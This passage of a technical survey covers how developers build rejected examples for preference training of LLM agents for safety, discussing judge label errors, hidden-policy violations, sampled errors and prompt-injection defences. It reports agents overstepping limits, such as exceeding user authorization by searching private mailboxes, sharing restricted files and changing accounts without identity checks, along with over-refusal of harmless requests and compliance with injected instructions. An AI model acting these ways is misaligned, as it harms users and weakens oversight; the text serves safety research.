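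*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tries to prevent the fall with a two-level training procedure, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure of distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still called displacement a critical issue for this family of methods. It also argues that very similar pairs may contain useful information even when a margin-based loss can't use it safely.

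### Wrong labels

When a judge labels the runs, subtle violations are the ones it tends to miss.

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, trained PolicyGuard-4B, a small model that judges whether a web agent's run broke a given rule. In one of their examples, each item in a shopping cart is acceptable, but together they exceed a $200 budget. PolicyGuard-4B made 1,091 errors in 12,000 test cases, and 90.3% of the errors were missed violations. Wen and colleagues inspected 100 of the errors and found several common causes, including conditional rules about scrolling, confusion between clicking on a text box and typing in it, and missing final confirmations.

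Violations make up 42.4% of the whole benchmark. If the test set has the same share, PolicyGuard-4B missed about 19% of violations and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of compliant runs. Its verdicts are therefore much more reliable for rejected runs than for chosen ones. About 1 in 40 of the runs it flagged was compliant, while about 1 in 8 of those it passed contained a violation.

The true figures are uncertain because another language model produced most of the benchmark's labels. People who checked 287 of the labels agreed with 89.8% of them, so some of PolicyGuard-4B's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. A general safety filter would be even less accurate. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, classified only 42.5% of cases correctly, about the same accuracy it would get by labeling every run a violation.

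Task success doesn't show that a run followed the rules. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) introduced AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check each run against them. They applied it to customer-service runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. Of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

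Most of these breaches probably did little harm. Across all 140 of the model's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But o4-mini, another of the models, made account changes seven times without verifying the customer's identity. A developer who picked chosen runs by task score could reward such changes. AgentPex's accuracy is also uncertain, since Sharma and colleagues checked only 15 of its verdicts on response rules by hand. Thirteen of these were flagged violations, and all 13 flags were correct, but this is little evidence of how many violations AgentPex missed.

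#### How wrong pairs cancel correct ones

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs, each contrasting a payment to Northfield Energy with one to NF Collections. If the judge misses the violation in a pair, both runs look compliant and tie. The developer could discard the pair or rank the runs by another score. If that score measures task completion, the wrong run might well rank higher, because paying whoever the bill names looks like finishing the job.

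At the first training step, every pair has the same weight. If the pairs also have similar gradients, the strength of the lesson depends on the number of correctly labelled pairs minus the number of wrongly labelled ones:

| Violations the judge misses | Ties discarded | Ties go to the violating run |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 81 | 62 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | −20 |

In the bottom right cell, training teaches the agent to break the rule. The judge's overall accuracy can hide this. If 400 of 500 pairs contain blatant failures and are all labeled correctly, the judge is still 88% accurate even if it mislabels 60 of the remaining 100.

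Wrong pairs also gain influence during training. If 81 pairs rank two texts correctly and 19 rank the same texts in reverse, their gradients cancel once the correct pairs reach a DPO margin of 1.45. Each correct pair then has a weight of 0.19 and each wrong one a weight of 0.81, so training can't widen the margin further.

The easiest remedy is to discard ties. Where possible, developers can avoid the judge by having a program check the rule, or by creating the violation themselves with a known edit. Programs can also be too strict, as Yu's was when it refused actions that the user's task had requested. If people have time to check only some of the data, it is better to spend more of that time on the chosen runs, where a judge like PolicyGuard-4B leaves most of its errors. Checking these runs matters even more when the loss includes a supervised term, which would train the agent to imitate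 any violation in them.

### Missing information

Even a correct label can't help if the agent lacks the fact that justifies it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to HR and management, but neither its name nor the tool results show this, so the assistant shares the whole folder and breaks the rule.

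Wu and Gong gave each of five models 60 risky tasks of this kind and 60 safe ones. The models broke the hidden rule in 286 of 300 risky runs. When the researchers added the company's general rules to the prompt, but still withheld facts such as which files were restricted, violations fell to 122 of 300. They ranged from 15 in 60 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 in 60 for GPT-5.4 nano.

The reduction shows that a model can avoid some violations without knowing the deciding fact, perhaps by treating suspicious requests more carefully, but it doesn't show that the models could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones. On the safe tasks, Wu and Gong measured how often a model broke a rule but not how often it held back needlessly, so any increase in over-avoidance is unknown. Their prompt also told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the number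 of violations.

The study tested existing models and trained none of them, but the effect such cases would have in preference training follows from the loss. Suppose the agent sees exactly the same text whether or not a file is restricted. For a restricted file, the chosen action is to withhold it and the rejected action is to share it. For an unrestricted file, the labels are reversed. The two pairs then have the same input and the same texts in opposite order, so their gradients cancel at the first step.

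If the data contains three restricted files for every unrestricted one, the pushes toward withholding and sharing balance at a DPO margin of $\ln 3\approx1.1$ in favour of withholding. At $\beta=0.1$, the model margin has then moved by 11 toward withholding, which multiplies the odds of withholding by about 60,000. An agent that was 100 times more likely to share than to withhold would become about 600 times more likely to withhold any file, restricted or not. Training might stop before that point, but it can only move the agent toward whichever action is more common in the data. Safety datasets usually contain more violations than permitted cases, so the likely result is over-avoidance.

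Developers can create such pairs without noticing if the judge sees more than the agent does. A judge with access to the bank's fraud database might reject a payment because the account is under investigation, although the agent saw only an ordinary bill. One way to find these pairs is to show a reviewer only what the agent saw and ask which action is right. If the reviewer can't tell, the agent can't learn the difference from that pair.

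The best remedy is to give the agent the fact, for example by having the file tool return each document's permitted audience. If the agent has a tool for looking up the fact, the chosen run should use that tool in both the restricted and the unrestricted case, then act on the result. If the agent can't have access to the fact, a separate program has to enforce the rule.

Wu and Gong built such a program, Sentinel, which checks each proposed action against a record of the company's people, files and permissions. It classified 93% of runs correctly, with 5 false alarms and 37 missed violations. Like the agent, Sentinel needed the relevant facts to judge an action correctly. In a separate test, the share of violations it caught fell from 100% to 40% when Wu and Gong deleted the labels for how widely each person or file could receive or share information.

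## Errors sampled from the agent being trained

Developers who build near misses have to guess which mistakes the agent would make. They can avoid guessing by running the agent and keeping the mistakes it makes. The example with three actions suggests that this should work well, because frequent errors are the most useful to reject, and those are the errors that keep turning up in samples.

### The sampling loop

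The procedure has six steps:

1. **Run.** The agent attempts each training task several times, usually in a simulated environment where it can't lose real money or delete real files.
2. **Judge.** A program, a language model or a person decides which runs broke a rule.
3. **Keep.** The violating runs become candidates for the rejected side.
4. **Pair.** Each violating run gets a compliant run of the same task as its chosen partner.
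5. **Train.** The agent trains on the pairs with DPO or a similar loss.
6. **Sample again.** The updated agent attempts the tasks, and the loop starts over.

If the agent wrote both runs in a pair, they share its style, so phrasing and formatting reveal less about which run is which. The runs can still involve very different situations, so Lee and colleagues paired single actions instead.

### Violating and compliant runs of the same task

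The fourth step needs both kinds of run for the same task, and sampling doesn't always produce both. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed what a user has authorized when no attacker is involved. In one of their examples, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to add detail to the draft. Their benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a compliant way to finish and a tempting shortcut. A program flags any run that contains a tool call from a prepared list of violations.

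They ran 13 models four times on each task. The first two columns below come from their results, and the last gives the range those figures allow:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Tasks with a violation in at least one run | Tasks with both kinds of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 12–36% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 72.9% | 17–50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.0% | 59.5% | 19–58% |
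| Ministral-3-8B | 32.3% | 49.0% | 22–49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.8% | 25.1% | 11–25% |

The range follows from the difference between the first two columns. If all four runs of a task break the rule, or none do, the task adds the same amount to both columns. A task with one, two or three violating runs adds a full task to the second column but a quarter, a half or three quarters of a task to the first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the columns differ by 9.1 points, so between 12% and 36% of tasks must have had mixed results. This assumes that every task had all four runs, which is nearly true.

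If Qwen3.5-4B had the same 45% chance of a violation on every task, four runs would include at least one with a violation and one without on 87% of tasks. The actual share is at most 58%, because some tasks lead to a violation in almost every run and others in almost none. For the three models with the highest violation rates, tasks with at least one violation had violations in an average of 83% to 86% of their runs.

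This leaves developers with many violations and no compliant run to pair them with. They can sample more runs, take the chosen run from an expert or another model, or correct the agent's action with feedback, as Lee and colleagues did. When Cao and colleagues pooled up to 32 runs per task from eight models, 86% of tasks had at least one run that finished the job without a violation.

A run without a violation can still be a bad example. Llama-4-Maverick broke a rule in only 2.9% of its runs, but it completed just 26.9% of the tasks. If developers chose runs only because they had no violations, they could train an agent to do nothing.

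These rates are higher than in ordinary work because Cao and colleagues built the tasks to tempt the agent. The list of violations omits any that nobody anticipated. A person checked 20 of the tasks and confirmed the intended compliant path in 14.

### Why stored errors go stale

Training changes which errors the agent makes. Suppose the banking assistant can go wrong in three ways when it pays a bill, and the first round of training lowers the logit of the most common error by 3 while leaving the other logits alone. With invented starting probabilities:

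| Outcome | Probability at first | Probability after one round | Share of stored errors | Share of fresh errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays correctly | 0.600 | 0.839 | | |
| Pays NF Collections | 0.300 | 0.021 | 75% | 13% |
| Pays the bill twice | 0.080 | 0.112 | 20% | 70% |
| Guesses the amount without opening the bill | 0.020 | 0.028 | 5% | 17% |

Three quarters of the stored pairs target an error the agent now makes 2% of the time. Paying twice has become the main problem, but only a fifth of the pairs address it.

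The DPO weight corrects for this only slowly. At $\beta=0.1$, the pair with NF Collections has a DPO margin of 0.3, so its weight has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.43, although the error has become 14 times rarer. More training on that pair mostly lowers the probability of an already improbable output, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest.

Fresh samples solve the problem but require new runs and new judgments, so developers have to decide how often to refresh the data. A fixed set takes the least work, while online reinforcement learning generates new runs throughout training.

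### One-step errors at expert states

*Agentic-DPO* makes sampling cheaper by having the agent produce one action at a time instead of a whole run. It starts from a collection of expert runs and first trains the agent to imitate them. The frozen result becomes the reference model. Then each round works as follows:

1. Take a batch of steps from the expert runs. At each step, show the current agent what the expert saw and sample four possible actions.
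2. Discard any action that the software can't parse, and any that matches the expert's in tool and arguments.
3. Of those left, reject the action to which the agent gives the highest probability. If none are left, skip the step.
4. Train the agent to prefer the expert's action, then start the next round with the updated agent.

The main experiments use five rounds. The environment never carries out the sampled actions, so the agent can propose emptying an account without anyone losing money.

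The loss modifies standard DPO by dividing $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's token count, so that long actions don't dominate, and by adding a supervised term that keeps the agent imitating the expert. Training also presents each pair in several formats, with different syntax and tool names, so that the agent learns the decision regardless of notation. In some examples, the history includes an earlier mistake and its correction.

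#### Results on customer service

The table shows success on the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated shop customer over a long conversation. The models are three sizes of Qwen3.5, and each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Imitation with varied formats | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
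| DPO on whole runs (ETO) | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Online reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

The largest model's success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.4%. The lead of 1.4 points over reinforcement learning is well within the variation between training runs, so the two methods performed about equally. But a training step took only 1.6 times as long as in plain imitation, compared with 13.6 times for reinforcement learning, which has to generate new conversations at every step.

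These figures measure task success, not safety. The method rejects every valid action that differs from the expert's, even if the difference is harmless, without checking whether the action breaks a rule. For example, if the expert opens the electricity bill first and the agent checks the balance first, the balance check is rejected. To use the method for safety, developers would need to judge the sampled actions and keep only the violations as rejected examples.

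#### What the negatives contributed

*Agentic-DPO* tests the parts of the recipe on StableToolBench, a test of tool use. The scores for the 2-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation with varied formats | 83.4% |
| Full method | 90.9% |
| Full method without the supervised term | 72.5% |
| Full method without varied formats | 88.0% |
| Full method without the initial imitation stage | 0.0% |

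Without the supervised term, training on the agent's errors left it worse than imitation alone. Likelihood displacement could explain this if the expert's action lost probability along with the rejected one. In the paper's analysis of a single decision, which leaves out the adjustment for length, the supervised term is initially about 125 times as strong as the DPO term. Each round also adds more training on expert actions along with the new errors, so some of the 7.5-point gain over imitation may come from that extra training.

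The paper varies the number of samples per step but doesn't compare the most probable error with a random one. Accuracy rose as the number of samples increased from one to somewhere between two and four, then levelled off. More samples let the method choose a more probable error, but they also raise the chance of finding any error. If the agent disagrees with the expert in 30% of samples, one sample yields a pair at 30% of steps and four samples yield one at 76%. The gain from extra samples could therefore come from having more pairs.

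The experiment on refreshing the errors has a similar limitation. The smallest model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit, the 4-billion-parameter model improved more slowly, and the largest did best after one round. But each round adds training and new expert steps as well as fresh errors. Without a comparison model trained equally long on the first round's errors, we can't tell how much less useful those errors become as training continues. The largest model gained almost nothing from later rounds, so stale errors probably weren't the main thing holding it back on this test.

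#### States the expert never reaches

The agent practises only in situations from the expert runs. If it pays the wrong company and then has to decide whether to tell the user, no expert step covers that decision. The examples with an earlier mistake in the history help a little, but those mistakes were inserted and are already corrected.

The gap may matter less for a first violation. In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, the temptation appears in the result of a compliant tool call, so an agent that follows the expert's path will encounter it. One-step sampling could catch a violation there before the situation gets worse.

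### Training a second model to fail

The older approach is to sample whole runs. Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization, or ETO (Song et al., 2024), pairs the agent's failed runs with expert runs of the same tasks and trains on the pairs with DPO. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi et al., 2025) argues that these raw failures give too weak a contrast. When the agent fails badly, DPO mainly makes the few expert runs more likely, and the agent overfits to them.

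In one example, a user of the simulated shop WebShop wants a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. The ETO agent clicks an early search result, picks the size and buys the curtain without checking whether it is washable or within the budget. The agent gets half the possible reward. Such a run differs from an expert's in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

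To fix this, they train a second model, the failure agent. It starts from the same weights as the main agent and trains only on pairs of failed runs, with the higher-reward run as the chosen one. This should teach it to fail while coming close to success. On the curtain task, it compares products, checks the washing instructions and the price, and gets three quarters of the reward.

The main agent then trains on three kinds of pairs: expert runs paired with its own failures, expert runs paired with the failure agent's failures, and better failures paired with worse ones. The two models take turns training, for three rounds on two benchmarks and five on the third. The failure agent's runs are scripted negatives for the main agent, but the two models should have similar styles because they share an origin.

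#### Results

The tests were WebShop, science experiments in a text-based world (ScienceWorld) and database queries (InterCodeSQL). Rewards run from 0 to 100, and the table gives the average of four scores, since ScienceWorld has two test sets:

| Model | Imitation | ETO | With the failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.8 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.3 | 59.6 | 66.3 |

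Jung and colleagues report an average of 64.1 for Llama with the failure agent, but their four scores average 63.1, so the gain over ETO is 4.7 points, not 5.8. For both models, ETO alone achieved about three quarters of the total improvement over imitation. Training on raw failures therefore helped a great deal, even though they may be a weaker signal than near successes.

Adding a second model doesn't explain the gain. When Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with a second model trained with ordinary ETO, the WebShop score was 62.8, compared with 66.7 for the full method and 63.0 for ETO.

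It is less clear that the gain came from failures closer to success. They counted a failed run as a hard negative if it earned at least 60% of the reward:

| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed, ETO | 48.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Runs that failed, failure agent | 60.4% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| Hard negatives among failed runs, ETO | 47% | 22% | 8% |
| Hard negatives among failed runs, failure agent | 41% | 28% | 14% |

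On WebShop, the failure agent failed more often, but a smaller proportion of its failures came close to success. The main agent still improved by 3.7 points. More failures, more varied failures or the additional pairs in which both runs failed could explain this. On the other two tests, the failures were more frequent and closer to success.

#### What would change for safety

Partial credit makes sense for shopping, where a curtain of the right size is better than a random item. In safety training, it is riskier to use pairs in which both runs fail. In the banking example, the chosen run might pay £84 to NF Collections while the rejected one empties the account. The method's supervised term trains the agent to imitate the chosen run in every pair, so it would make the smaller violation more likely. Developers could avoid this by leaving out such pairs or applying the supervised term only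 to compliant runs.

*Agentic-DPO* addresses the same weakness in ETO without a second model. The agent acts from the expert's position, so it can make only one mistake before the comparison, and even a crude error differs from the correct run in only one action. Both methods outscored ETO in their own experiments, but those experiments didn't compare the two methods with each other.

### Safety training on runs from 27 models

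Plaut measured safety directly, but most of the training data came from models other than the agent being trained. None of the open-weight models produced enough safe runs, so he added several of OpenAI's models to the pool. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, GPT-5 averaged 2.62 out of 3 for safety, while the three trained models that contributed runs averaged between 1.39 and 1.74. So the chosen runs probably came disproportionately from OpenAI's newer models, and the rejected runs from weaker ones. The agent could therefore have learned differences in style as well as in safety.

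He took every pair of runs of the same task that had the required safety gap of 2 points. Two judges, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, produced separate sets of 11,073 and 13,380 pairs. He built similar sets for helpfulness. He trained the agents on half of the 144 tasks and tested them on the other half. Each agent was scored by the judge whose labels it hadn't trained on, to guard against an agent that had merely learned one judge's preferences.

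DPO on the safety pairs made all four models much safer on the new tasks. One task asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record. After training, it asked the user for the dose.

Most of the effect of safety training remained after a second stage of training on helpfulness. Models trained in this order scored 0.84 on average, on a scale where 0 is the safety of a model trained only on helpfulness and 1 is that of a model trained only on safety. In the reverse order, safety training removed almost all the gains in helpfulness. Plaut notes that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective in this setup, which would also make safety appear to persist.

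Across all the training recipes, models became less helpful as they became safer, and changes in one measure accounted for 77% of the variance in the other. Training on pairs chosen for both safety and helpfulness didn't change this pattern, although the data contained runs that scored well on both. A lack of data may be the reason, since there were far fewer of these pairs (2,093 and 3,580 in the two sets).

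The labels may also contribute to over-avoidance. A total refusal typically gets a safety score of 3, the same as a run that gathers the missing information and then completes the task correctly. Either can be the chosen run in a safety pair. DPO on such pairs doesn't train the agent to prefer careful work to refusal, so some over-avoidance is to be expected.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether an agent learns more from its own errors than from other models' errors. Mistral NeMo 12B, the one trained model outside the pool, had results similar to the others', which shows that an agent can learn from errors it didn't make. But the other three had each supplied only about 4% of the runs, so the experiment compares models trained on very little of their own data with one trained on none.

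### Comparing the agent's current runs

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for safety on its own runs, sampled throughout training so that the data doesn't go stale. In its method, MOSAIC, the agent attempts each task four times. A language model then compares each pair of runs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A run's main reward is one point per win and half a point per tie, and reinforcement learning makes higher-reward runs more likely.

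The judge compares runs because separate scores can fail to show when the agent went wrong. For example, an agent that follows an injected instruction, opens a sensitive page and then stops may end in the same state as one that refused at once, but comparing the two runs clearly shows that the second is safer.

The training tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 harmful, harmless and mixed tasks. On other benchmarks, two of the three models changed in opposite directions:

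| | Qwen2.5-7B before → after | Phi-4 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious requests | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 13% → 15% | 43% → 19% |
| Success of injections in tool results | 40% → 33% | 28% → 39% |

Qwen started out too willing to do harm and became safer with training. Phi-4 started out refusing almost half of the harmless requests, and training made it more useful but also easier to attack. This fits the idea that using an agent's own runs focuses training on its most common faults. But the results don't isolate that effect, because MOSAIC also teaches the agent to write out safety checks and gives it a special tool for refusing.

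Comparing an agent's own runs with each other also has a limit. If all four runs make the same mistake, the judge has no better run to pick, so the agent learns nothing about safety from that task. *Agentic-DPO* attributes the weak results of reinforcement learning on StableToolBench to this problem, because the four attempts at a step were often all right or all wrong.

### Rare and severe errors

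Sampling finds an agent's common errors but seldom its rare ones, and some of the rare ones may be the most harmful. Suppose developers run the banking assistant four times on each of 500 tasks, and it never empties an account. After these 2,000 runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of emptied accounts is below 0.15%. An assistant that handles a million payments could still empty 1,500 accounts at that rate.

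Choosing the most probable error makes the imbalance worse. With one sample, the agent in the three-action example produces the near miss 39 times as often as the blatant failure (0.39 against 0.01). With four samples and the selection rule in *Agentic-DPO*, the blatant failure becomes the rejected action only if it appears and the near miss doesn't:

| Result of four samples | Probability |
|---|---|
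| Near miss rejected | 86.2% |
| Blatant failure rejected | 0.9% |
| No error sampled | 13.0% |

The ratio is now about 97 to 1, which is a sensible use of the data for reducing the total number of violations. But where severe errors matter most, developers should keep every severe error they sample, or give more weight to the pairs that contain one.

Developers can script examples of errors that never appear in samples, or change the situation so that the agent makes the error more often. Cao and colleagues took the second approach while building their benchmark. They ran two models four times each on every draft task. If fewer than two of the eight runs broke a rule, or if no run completed the required steps, another model revised the task. The average number of violating runs rose from 1.02 on the first drafts to 2.01 after one revision, and barely changed after a second.

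The resulting errors are still the agent's own, although a designer chose the temptation. The method works best for errors that are already fairly common. If an agent empties an account once in 10,000 runs, a revision that doubled the rate would still yield only two such errors in 10,000 runs.

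## How large the gap between chosen and rejected should be

Even when the rejected runs are sampled from the agent itself, developers still have to choose which runs to pair and how much weight to give each pair. Some studies find that an obvious contrast teaches a model the wrong lesson, but others get better results by discarding the close pairs.

### When different authors write the two sides

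Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied the question in safety training for chat models. They fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Then they ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, making the preference pairs in seven ways. They tested each resulting model on 100 harmful requests, such as writing a script to exploit a software vulnerability. GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

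| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the label | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | The model's own | The source | 64% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | The source | 56% | 53.8% |
| A larger open-weight model's | The model's own | The source | 50% | 54.8% |
| From a pool of six small models | From the same pool | A reward model | 26% | 28.3% |
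| From a pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o | From the same pool | A reward model | 30% | 22.2% |
| From the dataset | From the dataset | People | 27% | 25.7% |
| The model's own | The model's own | A reward model | 16% | 14.3% |

Pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the lowest attack success on all six models. With only 100 requests, the differences between 26%, 27% and 30% could easily be chance, but the difference between 56% and 16% could not. Prompts from a second safety dataset produced the same pattern.

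The result is less clear-cut under a cruder measure, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, the pool of eleven models did best or tied for best on all six. Neither measure shows whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

#### A loss near zero

The training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen side, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the model being trained wrote both sides. At a loss of 0.01, the DPO margin is 4.6 and a pair's weight in the gradient is a fiftieth of what it was at the start. The GPT-4o pairs had therefore almost stopped changing the model early in training, yet the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

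Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. To check how easy this would be, they trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. A linear classifier scores a text by adding up its weighted features. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly every chosen response close to 1 and nearly every rejected response close to 0. The scores overlapped much more when the model had written both responses.

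This doesn't prove that style was the cue. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one complied, a linear classifier could also separate them easily, by the difference that training is meant to teach. The classifier also measures a property of the whole dataset, not of each pair. Suppose the agent pays NF Collections in every near miss in the banking data. The two runs in each pair are almost identical, but a classifier could separate all of them by that name. Varying the wrong payee, and including cases where NF Collections is the right one, would remove the shortcut.

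#### The optimum at moderate separability

Wang and colleagues then plotted attack success against the classifier's loss for all the models and datasets. Attack success was lowest when the data was moderately separable. They suggest that data that is very easy to separate lets a model rely on superficial cues, while very hard data has contradictory labels or too little difference in safety between the chosen and rejected responses.

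The plot shows a correlation across datasets that also differed in who wrote and who labelled the responses. Nobody varied separability while keeping those factors fixed, so a developer can't assume that making a dataset moderately separable would make the agent safer.

#### Length, format and relevance

The researchers also tried to find the superficial cue. They worked with the pairs that combine a chosen response from the dataset with the model's own rejected one, apparently on Llama-2-7B, whose attack success of 51% matches their starting figure. They removed one suspected cue at a time:

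| Change to the data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Make the average lengths of the two sides similar | 49% |
| Delete speaker labels, list symbols and other stray formatting | 60% |
| Keep only pairs whose two responses are equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of these changes helped, and even the 9-point rise after the clean-up is within the range of chance for 100 requests. The tests make it unlikely that any one of these cues was the only cause. But responses with the same average length can still differ in how much their lengths vary, and a model could switch to another cue when only one is missing. It could also still use vocabulary and tone.

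### Mismatch or source

When the rate dropped from 56% to 16%, the source of the chosen response had changed, and so had whether it matched the rejected one. The rejected responses were the model's own in both cases, so the drop is not evidence for training on a model's own errors.

The human-labelled pairs allow a better test. They have the same chosen responses as the pairs in the table's first row, but their rejected responses also come from the dataset. When the model's own responses replaced those rejected ones, attack success rose from 27% to 64% on Llama-3.1-8B, and it also rose on the other five models. A model's own rejected responses can therefore make training worse when the chosen ones come from another source. No experiment paired the model's own chosen responses with rejected ones from another source.

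Wrong labels are another possible explanation. In the three worst recipes, nobody checked which response was safer. A model already trained on 50,000 safety examples would probably refuse some of the requests, and DPO would then train it against those refusals. If GPT-4o had refused too, the pair would contrast two refusals, and training on such pairs reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o recipe in which a reward model picks the better response, but their table of safety results doesn't include it. Those results would help separate the effect of bad labels from that of mismatched style. The table also omits the models' attack success before DPO, so readers can't tell whether the worst recipes made the models less safe or only failed to improve them.

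Using the same model to write both the chosen and rejected responses isn't enough either. In the Meta-SecAlign comparison, both responses in each pair came from a single model, but training on GPT-5's responses still gave worse protection than training on the model's own.

A style mismatch may matter less for agents because tool calls leave less room for style than paragraphs do. An agent's messages and reasoning still leave plenty. *Agentic-DPO* pairs an expert's action with the agent's own error, much like the worst recipes here, and still raised task success. It first trains the agent to imitate the expert, which brings their styles closer before preference training starts.

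### LocalAlign's weighting rule

If easy pairs teach shortcuts, developers could give close pairs more influence. Gong and colleagues do this in the last stage of LocalAlign, because the answers to their planted commands vary in how near they come to the correct one. Instead of a single $\beta$, each pair gets its own:

1. For each pair $i$ in the batch, compute the model margin $M_i$ with the current weights.
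2. Standardize it within the batch and reverse the sign: $z_i=(\bar M-M_i)/s$, where $\bar M$ is the batch's mean margin and $s$ its standard deviation. Pairs with smaller margins than average get positive values.
3. Apply the function $\tanh$, which keeps the result between −1 and 1.
4. Set $\beta_i=\beta_0\exp(\lambda\tanh z_i)$, with $\beta_0=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$.

Every $\beta_i$ therefore lies between 0.037 and 0.272. The real batches contain 256 pairs, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The first and last margins below come from the invented banking figures, and the middle pair rejects an overpayment of £840. The mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 15.25. The last two columns give the strength with which each pair pushes its model margin upward, assuming that training has already raised all three margins by 5:

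| Rejected action | Model margin | $z_i$ | $\tanh z_i$ | $\beta_i$ | Push with $\beta_i$ | Push with $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays NF Collections | −4 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.224 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Pays £840 instead of £84 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.121 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Empties the account | 33 | −1.31 | −0.86 | 0.042 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

Ordinary DPO gives all three pairs the same weight because they have the same DPO margin. The weighting rule gives the near miss almost three times as much weight as the emptied account.

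With these values of $\beta_i$, the ratio would have been 5.3 at the first training step. It then shrinks because a larger $\beta$ also makes the pair's weight fall faster, so the rule favours close pairs most strongly at the start. If the near miss kept its $\beta$ of 0.224, its push would drop below that of ordinary DPO once its model margin had risen by about 8.

The model margin is only a rough measure of closeness. It compares the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers, so a wrong answer that is close to the correct one can still have a large margin if its style is unfamiliar to the model. The margin also tends to grow with the length of the rejected text, since every extra token lowers that text's probability. The rule therefore favours errors the model is likely to make. In the example with three actions, those are the most useful errors to reject.

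#### The ablation

Gong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same near-target data with four versions of the rule. Attack success with fixed attacks was:

| Weighting | HotpotQA | Qasper | InjecAgent (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Batch weighting with raw margins | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| With standardized margins, without $\tanh$ | 19.0% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
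| Full rule | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

On Qasper, attack success was 24.0% with the unbounded version that used raw margins, 20.0% with ordinary DPO, and 7.0% with the full rule. Training did not converge when each example's weight was adjusted without reference to its batch.

Without the bound from $\tanh$, the exponential would give a pair three standard deviations below the batch's mean margin a $\beta$ of 2.0, twenty times the base value. A few unusual pairs could then dominate the update.

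If HotpotQA and Qasper each have 100 test cases, the improvement from ordinary DPO to the full rule is larger than the choice of test cases would normally produce by chance, but the differences among the other three versions are not. Gong and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and scores might vary by several points between runs. They also didn't assign the same set of $\beta$ values to pairs at random, which would show whether the benefit came from favouring close pairs.

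Ordinary DPO on near-target data had already reduced attack success on InjecAgent to 1.2%, so the weighting rule had little left to improve. The evidence that weighting matters therefore comes from question answering.

*HPS* (2025), a method for general preference training, also focuses on close competitors. It is meant to make harmful output less likely by widening the margin between the preferred response and the closest dispreferred one.

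Favouring small margins is risky when labels are unreliable. If a judge has swapped the chosen and rejected responses, a model that already prefers the better one will give the pair a negative margin, and LocalAlign's rule will then assign it a large $\beta$. Gong and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they construct each rejected answer to obey a planted command.

### The case for large gaps

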